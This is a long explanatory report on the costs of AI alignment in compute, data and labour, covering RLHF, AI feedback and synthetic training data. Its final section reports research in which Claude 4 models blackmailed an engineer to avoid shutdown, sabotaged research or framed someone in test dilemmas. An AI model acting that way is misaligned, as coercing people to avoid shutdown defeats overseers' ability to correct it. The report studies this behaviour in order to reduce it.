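# Does the cost of AI alignment fall on compute, on data, or on both?

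## What counts as the cost of alignment, and how can it be split by resource?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. Researchers call the cost of this effort the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI risk, defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This includes developer time, additional computing power and lost performance, as well as money.

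At one extreme there is no alignment tax, because the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and none at all. LessWrong says the tax is likely somewhere between these extremes. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that the tax is below zero, meaning that alignment work makes a system better than its unaligned alternative.

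The idea began as a claim about time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an essay now on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, roughly human abilities. The projects have the same ideas and similar computing resources, but one takes every shortcut while the other hurries but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supported this with analogies (space probes that nobody can repair after launch, NASA software at 100 times the usual cost per line) and a list of likely chores, such as building extra modules, running longer tests and getting human approval for major events. The 50% figure is an experienced guess about how engineering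 projects go and is not based on measurement.

The phrase "alignment tax" came later. According to Wiktionary's entry for it, the computer scientist Paul Christiano used it in a talk in August 2019 and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and an AI that is simply competent. He distinguished two responses, which were to persuade companies and governments to accept the tax or to do research that lowers it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI had aligned its model GPT-3, and they used "alignment tax" to mean lower scores on certain language tests. Researchers still use the same term for months of delay, a gap in competence and points lost on a benchmark, although these are different quantities.

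### Where in a model's life the cost arises

A developer can spend resources on alignment at three stages. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model picks up general knowledge by learning to predict very large amounts of text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Its main inputs are data and compute, the amount of calculation that chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours.

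Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately intensive in compute and highly intensive in labour, though artificial training examples are reducing the labour needed.

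Inference means running the trained model to produce output, so it uses compute every time a user asks a question. It takes more compute now that developers train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Performance, development and time to deployment

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind that early work on GPT-3, published *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* soon after ChatGPT launched. It separates a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. The performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs on a given ability than the unaligned baseline. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This was about nine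 months for GPT-3 and fell to about three for later models because the team could reuse much of its data and code.

The performance tax is hard to budget for because it is measured in lower test scores, so Leike converts it into compute. Suppose the unaligned model reaches performance Z and the aligned model only Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to reach Z, the tax is T%. The simplest way to use more compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a scorer keeps the best. If the aligned model must always write two answers to match the unaligned model's one, the tax is 100%.

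Leike's next example needs correcting. If the model requires best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and arrives at 40%. But the unaligned model would also have written one answer to each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra, and the tax is 30%. In general, when a share p of equally long tasks needs n answers each, the extra inference is

p × (n − 1)

of the baseline. This gives 100% for the always-two case, as it should, whereas Leike's second method would give 200% there. The 40% figure is right only if the system writes one answer, throws it away and then starts on four new ones.

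The result also depends on the answers being equally long. If the difficult tenth of tasks already accounts for half of all inference compute, three extra answers to each of them add 150% to the total. The scorer also needs compute, which the formula leaves out. The conversion works only where more attempts can recover what was lost to alignment. For example, a model that refuses a legitimate request because of its safety training may well refuse it on all four attempts.

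### Sorting the tax by resource

Leike's categories describe how the alignment tax affects a developer, and each can involve several resources. To find out whether a shortage of chips or a shortage of people would matter more, we need to split the tax into columns by resource and rows by how often it recurs.

| | Compute | Data | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Once, for a method** | Experiments to find out whether the method works | Prompts and examples that later models can reuse | Researchers and engineers who devise the method and write its code |
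| **Per model** | Training the reward model, fine-tuning, safety tests | Fresh examples and comparisons suited to the new model | Labellers, domain experts, staff who debug each run |
| **Per query** | Extra answers, or a monitor that checks the model's output | Keeping the records that later checks need | Reviewers who read the monitor's alerts |

The data column holds the cost of obtaining, licensing, storing or keeping examples and records. The labour column holds paid human time. The cost of a preference judgement counts as labour if the developer employs the labeller, but as data if the developer buys a dataset containing the judgement, because the dataset's price includes the labeller's wage. A monitor, in the bottom row, is a system that watches another model's actions, reasoning or internal activity and raises alerts.

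Lost performance and delay don't have their own columns. Leike's conversion counts lost performance as compute per query, when it can be converted. Delay is determined by the work in whichever cell takes longest.

The rows matter because costs in the upper two shrink with use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, points out that inference is a variable cost: unlike training, it does not become cheaper per user as the number of users grows. Let a method cost O once, with M models sharing it, let it cost a further P for each model, and let each model answer Q queries at an extra cost of v per query. The alignment tax on one query is then

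O/(M × Q) + P/Q + v.

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $20 million once on alignment research shared by ten models, another $5 million on each model, and a tenth of a cent on checking each query. If each model answers one billion queries, the alignment tax is 0.8 cents per query, and the recurring check accounts for 12.5% of it. At 100 billion queries per model, the tax falls to about 0.107 cents, and the check accounts for about 93%. A popular product can therefore absorb an expensive research programme more easily than a modest check on every answer.

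### Why published percentages do not add up

An overhead is one part of the alignment tax, given as a percentage of some base, and the choice of base can change the percentage by a factor of ten or more. For example, Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, the aligned version of GPT-3, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported compute for the main RLHF run on the largest model that comes to 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because Leike's includes salaries, labellers and code and is a share of the full cost of developing GPT-3, whereas the 1.6% compares only the compute used in two training runs.

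The compute cost of alignment can be measured against the cost of the final training run or against all research and development spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, artificial data and unreleased models. An alignment method that adds 10% to the cost of a final run would add about 1% to OpenAI's research compute bill and about 2.3% to MiniMax's, provided the method needs no extra experiments. New methods usually do need them, which would raise these figures. The estimates also cover only three companies and depend on assumed chip prices and utilisation.

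A large alignment tax can be bearable if it applies to a small enough part of a project, as an extreme example from Leike shows. Suppose AI systems do the alignment research for each new model, and this work would normally need compute worth 1% of the model's development cost. If those systems' own alignment hampers them so much that they need 1,000% more compute for the same work, the research would cost 11% of the original development cost instead of 1%, which raises the project's total cost by about 10%. The same tax on inference for paying customers would be ruinous, because each answer would cost eleven times as much as a rival's. Leike adds that the new model must not have a much higher performance tax than the old one, because otherwise the taxes compound from one generation to the next.

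Studies of lost ability have a similar problem, because they do not even share a unit. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's benchmark score minus its score after safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety cost as the probability that the unaligned model gives the more helpful of two answers. If there are no ties, two equally helpful models give a safety cost of 50%, whereas equal benchmark scores give a tax of zero. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), the tax is additional refusals on sensitive questions, and the answers the models still give are no less accurate. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that such work captures distinct aspects of a trade-off, and calls for measuring safety, preference and usefulness together.

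### Exchanging one resource for another

A developer who replaces human labellers with AI-generated examples moves a cost from labour to compute. Whether the total cost of alignment falls depends on prices, and the same method saves more money if wages rise and chips get cheaper. A study that reports only compute can therefore make a method look expensive when it has saved a great deal of human time, while a study that counts only labels can make a method look cheap when it has used a great deal of compute. Reporting a single total in dollars solves this problem for accounting, but not when chips are limited by law or physical supply, because a developer with plenty of money may still be unable to buy what the method needs.

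*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a stated safety target, which consists of a test and a tolerated rate of violations. Canale proposes three measures of this burden. The first is the number of distinct failures that a fixed search with a fixed budget finds, which depends on how good the search is; the second is the safety-training data or compute needed to push violations below the limit, which depends on the training recipe; and the third is the ability lost once the model has reached the target, which depends on which abilities are tested. Canale found no earlier paper that measures the burden directly across model sizes. Most published overheads omit at least one of the four items in the definition, usually the safety target, so a method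 that needs half the resources may also have achieved less.

### The disputed baseline

The definition of the alignment tax assumes an unaligned alternative. For modern models that alternative is not obvious, because the same post-training improves both ability and alignment, and a raw pretrained model can no longer seriously compete with anything on the market. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its performance gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning.

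In a 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues, human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. There are two honest ways to account for this gain. If all of InstructGPT's RLHF counts as a cost of alignment, alignment should also get credit for the gain, which makes the tax on usefulness negative. If the gain counts as ordinary product development, most of the RLHF is a cost of improving ability, and the alignment tax almost disappears from the budget.

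*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) complicates this further because its method adds artificial documents about AI behaviour to the pretraining data, so alignment begins before there is a finished "unaligned" model to use as a reference. The paper also counts implementation complexity, alongside lost ability, as part of the safety tax. That is sensible for a developer choosing between techniques, but complexity is hard to express as a percentage.

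The cleanest comparison is between an aligned design and an equally capable unaligned one that has had all the post-training needed for its capabilities and lacks only the alignment method in question. The alignment tax is then whatever the developer could have left out without making the product less capable. That includes a monitor used only to catch sabotage, but mostly excludes the preference comparisons that teach a model to follow instructions, since the model would be less capable without them. Many costs fall between these cases, and a study should state how it judged the split.

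### How much tax a developer can afford

Whether a given tax matters depends on what the aligned system is competing for. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes performance competitiveness (how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals), cost competitiveness (how cheaply its owner can build and run it) and date competitiveness (how soon it can exist). These correspond roughly to Leike's three taxes, but Kokotajlo counts running costs under cost competitiveness, and Leike's conversion turns a performance gap into a running cost.

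Kokotajlo uses imagined futures to distinguish date, cost and performance. If AI at some threshold begins to improve itself very rapidly, the date decides almost everything, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI agents take over the economy gradually, over decades, cost and performance decide the outcome and a delay hardly matters. In a long political struggle between a few powerful factions, the quality of AI advice matters far more than its price. An alignment method can therefore be competitive in one of these futures and hopeless in another. Kokotajlo judged that training AI systems to imitate humans and then scaling them up would do decently on date and less well on cost and performance, but called these judgements "mere hot takes".

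Today's market resembles the gradual case, with thin margins. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can easily switch. As evidence, Leike cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. Leike conceded that this is a correlation and that the products differed in other ways. But for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company, Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable, since they have no customers to lose. Delay is still a problem there, because alignment research that falls behind the growth of AI abilities would force a slowdown or a pause. Extra chips can often make up for lost performance, but they help less with delay when the slow step is a person. Yudkowsky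 had already named human approval of an AI's major actions as a step that would limit the pace of the whole project.

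## What does training on human feedback cost in compute and in human labour?

RLHF uses human time mostly at the start, when people write and compare answers, and compute mostly at the end, when the model is trained against a reward model. For InstructGPT, the best-documented early case, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors.

### The procedure, step by step

RLHF begins with labellers writing good answers to a set of prompts, which engineers then train the pretrained model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). This step takes little compute but a lot of labour, because writing an answer usually takes longer than judging one. RLHF also needs realistic prompts. At first OpenAI had to pay labellers to invent them, because customers rarely sent instructions to the raw GPT-3. Later, users of an early InstructGPT supplied 80% of the prompts for comparisons and all of those for reinforcement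 learning. A developer without users would have to buy or write these prompts.

The model next writes four to nine answers to a prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Ranking takes less labour than judging each pair separately, although 36 pairs from one ranking contain less information than 36 separate judgements. To save money, OpenAI had just one labeller judge most comparisons, even though its labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

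Engineers then train the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that, for two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

When the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts that labellers will prefer that answer 73% of the time. Training the reward model needs no new labour. It also needs little compute, because OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for main models of every size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable in training and would have greatly increased the compute needed for the next step.

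In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model answers new prompts and the reward model scores its answers. No labeller reads them. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 100 times likelier than before loses about 0.09 points. Compute goes on writing the answers, scoring them, running the starting model for comparison and updating the main model.

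| Step in InstructGPT | Human work | Prompts in the training set | Compute for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Writing answers | 12,725 | 4.9 petaflop/s-days |
| Comparisons and reward model | Ranking 4–9 answers per prompt | 33,207 | One pass through the data by a much smaller model |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 31,144 | 60 petaflop/s-days |

A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

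### InstructGPT's bill

GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The reinforcement learning run used 1.6% of that amount and supervised fine-tuning used 0.13%, for a total of 1.8%.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to training on ordinary pretraining text rather than to learning human preferences. OpenAI included this text during reinforcement learning to keep the model's scores on language benchmarks from falling. It used eight pretraining examples for each of about 256,000 practice answers. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If every pretraining example filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, this text took around 50 petaflop/s-days. Learning from the reward model would then have taken only about 10, or 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

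Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, which suggests that the final training runs were a small part of InstructGPT's cost. Developing GPT-3 cost more than its pretraining run, so if compute had the same price in both projects, the two final InstructGPT runs cost less than 1.8% as much as developing GPT-3. That is at most 36% of InstructGPT's development cost at the low end of Leike's range and 9% at the high end. The rest went on researchers, labellers, code and experiments.

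The same steps explain why the work took nine months. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists seven stages that must be done in order, from collecting prompts to a final human evaluation, and most of them need some repetition and debugging. Later models took only three months, but Leike did not expect the process to stay that fast, because once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need new methods, including AI-assisted evaluation, and will have to build the infrastructure for them.

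### Why more compute cannot replace missing labels

A reward model learns to imitate the labellers' judgement from a limited number of examples, and it makes mistakes. For example, if labellers often preferred longer answers because those answers happened to be more complete, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to score highly on the reward model, so the language model will learn to pad its answers. At first the score and the real quality rise together, but after a certain point the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

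The drift penalty limits the damage because answers close to the starting model's resemble those that labellers judged, but it also limits the improvement. Collecting more comparisons works better because it corrects the reward model's mistakes and lets training go further before quality drops.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured over-optimisation by letting a large reward model stand in for the human judges and training smaller reward models on its verdicts. For best-of-n sampling, they found that true quality followed the curve

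R(d) = d × (α − β′d),

where d is the square root of a standard measure of drift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), α is the initial rate of improvement and β′ reflects the harm from the reward model's errors. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β′), where it equals α²/(4β′). If better data halved β′ and left α unchanged, the model could drift twice as far before getting worse, and the best achievable quality would double. In their experiments, reward models trained on more comparisons generally gave better results.

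Past the peak, extra reinforcement learning makes the model worse, so the supply of human judgements limits how much compute is worth using. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the main model changes, because the new answers differ from those in the original comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating the training with new comparisons of the latest model's answers, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised.

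### What later models disclose

Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2 (2023), about thirty times the number of ranking tasks in InstructGPT's training set. The biggest American developers publish little about their current pipelines, so the detailed figures come from open projects, most of which now use a different mix of methods.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct. *mSFT* (2026) breaks down the training compute of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training took 0.52% of total training FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.32% for the 32-billion-parameter model. About 94% of post-training compute went to reinforcement learning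 with verifiable rewards. DPO, the only stage that used preferences, took about 0.01% of total training compute.

Post-training looks much larger when measured in days. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation, whose main model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. Post-training occupied about nine of those days, or 16%. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole project cost $2.75 million. The nine days include repeated runs to find good settings, and the final reinforcement learning runs lost at least a day to instability. The developers later continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, adding about $226,000 at the same price.

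The percentage is higher still for a project that starts from another developer's pretrained model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 17,205 chip-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning. Together these make up 34% of the chip-hours recorded for the released model, but that total excludes the original pretraining.

Most published figures also leave out failed attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final few runs. Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, took on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with about 7 billion parameters. If the 10 to 100 times estimate applied to OLMo 2, its post-training would rise from less than 1% of final training compute to between 3% and 52%, though the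 preference stage alone would still be at most about 1%.

Evaluation also takes compute. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which compares DPO settings across model sizes, evaluation used 3,395 of 11,849 chip-hours, or 29%. For the smallest model, evaluation used more chip-hours than training.

### Labels are a fixed cost and compute is not

Human comparisons cost the number of pairs judged times the price per pair, regardless of the size of the model trained on them. But the compute needed to train on those pairs grows in proportion to the model's number of parameters. From the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the 13-billion-parameter one, the number of preference pairs grew by 3%, from 366,700 to 377,700, while the compute for DPO grew by 91%.

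At these sizes, human labels would still cost far more than the compute. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate the price of one human comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. At that price, 377,700 pairs would cost $491,000. DPO on the 13-billion-parameter model took 3.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that is 25 chip-hours, or $50 at Olmo 3's price of $2 per chip-hour.

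Experiments narrow the gap between the labour and compute bills. If the developer used 100 times the final run's compute to find the right recipe, the compute bill would be $5,000, and the two bills would be equal for a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters. Reinforcement learning narrows the gap further. In a small-scale comparison, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports about 33 chip-hours for DPO and between 160 and 320 for a reinforcement learning method. At five to ten times the compute of DPO, the two bills would be equal at roughly 130 to 260 billion parameters. This rough calculation overstates the compute, since developers run most experiments on smaller models, but it suggests that labour is most of the cost of preference training for small models and that compute catches up as models grow.

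Leike likewise thought that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model, but added that companies with larger models have reason to spend more on aligning them. Developers also cannot reuse labels forever, because comparisons of an old model's answers contain little information about the mistakes of a much better one. They therefore have to pay for some new labels with each model.

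Training on a small amount of human feedback can also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on human judgements of summaries. Before this training, a judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 human examples, which cost $300, the figure fell to 20%. The model needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to return to its starting level, and 12,000 to reach 53%. One widely used set of human preferences also gave much worse results than another, even after standard cleaning.

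### What human data costs now

The $1.30 estimate covers only crowdworkers' pay, and the rates behind it date from 2022. Developers now buy a good deal of work from professionals. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer who came across the data company Mercor through another firm's advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour. It describes hundreds of people writing questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task would cost $135, about a hundred times as much as a crowdworker's comparison.

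Specialists cost even more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers. At Olmo 3's price, that would buy 200 H100 chip-hours, more than twice what DPO on the largest OLMo 2 model would need under the assumptions above.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that, across the industry, data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They divided the combined 2024 revenues of major data-labelling companies by the compute cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

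This ratio is a misleading guide to budgets because its denominator includes only the final training runs. Denain and Wu found that such runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of spending on research and development compute at three companies. If the same range held across the industry, labelling would have cost 30–70% as much as research and development compute.

Zhu and Kang's two case studies are weaker evidence. They calculate that data for the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 would have cost 28 times as much as its training compute, assuming a price of $100 for each of 140,000 examples. They note that the conclusion would hold even if that price were off by a factor of ten. It would not hold if the developer had taken most of the examples from existing sources or generated them with another model.

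Estimates for 2026 are larger and come mostly from people with an interest in the business. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts spending across all data vendors at about $7 billion a year, excluding work inside the AI companies. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates of over $10 billion a year from investors and insiders, but warns that there are no good statistics. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, the head of the labelling company Labelbox claims that every leading Western AI developer spends more than $1 billion a year on training data.

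*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the data vendor Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of AI models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so what a developer records as spending on Mercor's data is mostly wages, and the remaining third covers Mercor's other costs and profit.

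Compute budgets have grown too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, more than four times willdepue's figure for the entire data market. If OpenAI spends $1 billion on human data, that would equal about 3% of its planned training budget, or 24% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training in 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The share depends heavily on the company and the year, but on these figures compute is the larger expense.

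*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the pretraining text of 64 models, which is a separate cost from human feedback. Its estimates are at least ten times the models' training costs, and 300 times for GPT-4. Developers almost never pay this money, and an unaligned competitor would need the same text.

### How much of the spending buys alignment

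Most human data makes models more useful, so it falls outside the alignment tax if that tax includes only what a developer could leave out without making the product less capable. This was already largely true of InstructGPT. When labellers produced the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Only 0.4% of the prompts in the comparison training set contained an explicit safety constraint, and 6.9% involved sensitive content.

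Recent datasets show a similar emphasis. The recipe for Olmo 3's instruction-following models, which *Alignment Pretraining* reproduces, has 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. Tool use accounts for 11% of the demonstrations and Python programming for another 9%. Commercial demand has a similar emphasis. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI developers want models that do economically valuable work. willdepue credits targeted data collection with much of the past year's visible progress, including OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity.

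None of the spending estimates separates alignment from ability, and many purchases serve both. For example, a lawyer who marks an invented precedent as wrong makes the model more honest and better at law. If, for illustration, a tenth of a developer's $1 billion went on alignment, the cost would be $100 million, or 0.3% of OpenAI's planned training budget for 2026.

The alignment part may be small today, but it gets more expensive as models become more capable. A crowdworker can tell whether a chatbot's reply is rude, but it takes a specialist to tell whether a long legal argument is subtly misleading. If a lawyer at $400 an hour needs 15 minutes for one comparison, that comparison costs $100 instead of $1.30. A million comparisons, roughly what Meta collected for Llama 2, would cost $100 million instead of $1.3 million and take 250,000 hours of lawyers' time.

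## Can AI-written feedback and synthetic data replace the human labour?

A language model can compare two short answers for about one US cent, while a crowdworker's comparison costs about $1.30. Researchers call training on the model's comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It changes only one step of RLHF, in that a model replaces the human labeller. The reward model still learns from the comparisons as before. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLAIF has become a default method in post-training but has not fully replaced human data.

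### Judging by written principles

The method began at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and started from a model that had been trained on human feedback for helpfulness only.

In the first stage, this model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times. Each of the 182,831 prompts therefore yields one answer, four criticisms and four rewrites, or about 1.6 million pieces of text in all, none written by a labeller. Engineers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

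In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads both, along with a principle that asks, for example, which answer is less harmful, and must reply A or B. The label is not a plain vote but a share,

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)),

where p is the probability that the judge gives to each letter. A label of 0.55 tells the reward model that the two answers are nearly equal, which a single human vote can't do.

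| In Constitutional AI | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts designed to draw out harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Training comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Training comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | 18,409 | 0 |

Models made 57% of the training comparisons. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm.

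The method also saves time. Anthropic's earlier labellers rewarded evasive refusals, and the assistant learned to give them. Correcting this with human feedback would have meant collecting new labels. With a constitution, the developer can rewrite a principle and run the judge again.

### The price of a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI feedback directly, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Against a model that had only been fine-tuned, human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries 71% of the time and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither gap was statistically significant. The AI-feedback model did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model.

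Their estimate of the saving used GPT-4's price at the time, $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. One judgement read 830 tokens and wrote 61. Each label needed two judgements, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour one position. The cost was

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057.

A commercial labelling service would have charged about $0.67 for a person to read the same 304 words, nearly 12 times the AI price. The AI price was a stand-in, since the experiment's labels came from Google's PaLM 2. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the work or training the labellers.

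Model prices have fallen since then. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 and $40. At the 2023 token counts, the prices per label compare as follows.

| Who judges | Cost of one short comparison |
|---|---|
| Crowdworker, estimate by Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 |
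| Labelling service, 2023 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.057 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.009 |

Opus 5.5 is thus about 140 times cheaper than the crowdworker, and Anthropic halves the price for work that can wait. The preference pairs for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model would cost about $3,400 with Opus 5.5 instead of $491,000. That is still nearly 70 times the cost of the final preference-training run, so labelling remains the larger expense even when the money pays for compute instead of human labour.

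Two choices can raise the compute cost again. One is to have the judge write more reasoning before each label. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61, a label from Opus 5.5 would cost almost nine cents, more than one from GPT-4 did in 2023. The other is to drop the reward model and have the judge score every answer generated during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues found that raters preferred the results of this direct method 60% of the time over those of a reward model trained on labels from the same judge. But the cost of judging then grows with the length of the training run, instead of being limited to a fixed number of labels.

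The evidence that AI labels are as good as human ones comes from short conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. Even on these tasks, reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% versus 79% for summaries, and 68% versus 76% for helpful dialogue). People still liked the final models equally, so a reward model's accuracy only imperfectly predicts how well the final model will do.

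### Training on a specification and on synthetic documents

Developers can also teach a model what its constitution says. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to refer to its written safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Anthropic has models write many documents about Claude's constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

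In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of such data. They wanted to correct the behaviour of Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using software tools on its own. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

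| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with answers that reason about ethics | 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, a user faces an ethical problem and the model only gives advice, so the examples look little like the tests. Yet they achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to the reasons given in the answers. When they left out the last step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

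Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The developer therefore loses a working test and gains little safety. Training on the advice data did improve the audit results.

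In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. This approach needs much more text. One collection exceeded 300 million tokens, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the researchers added more documents.

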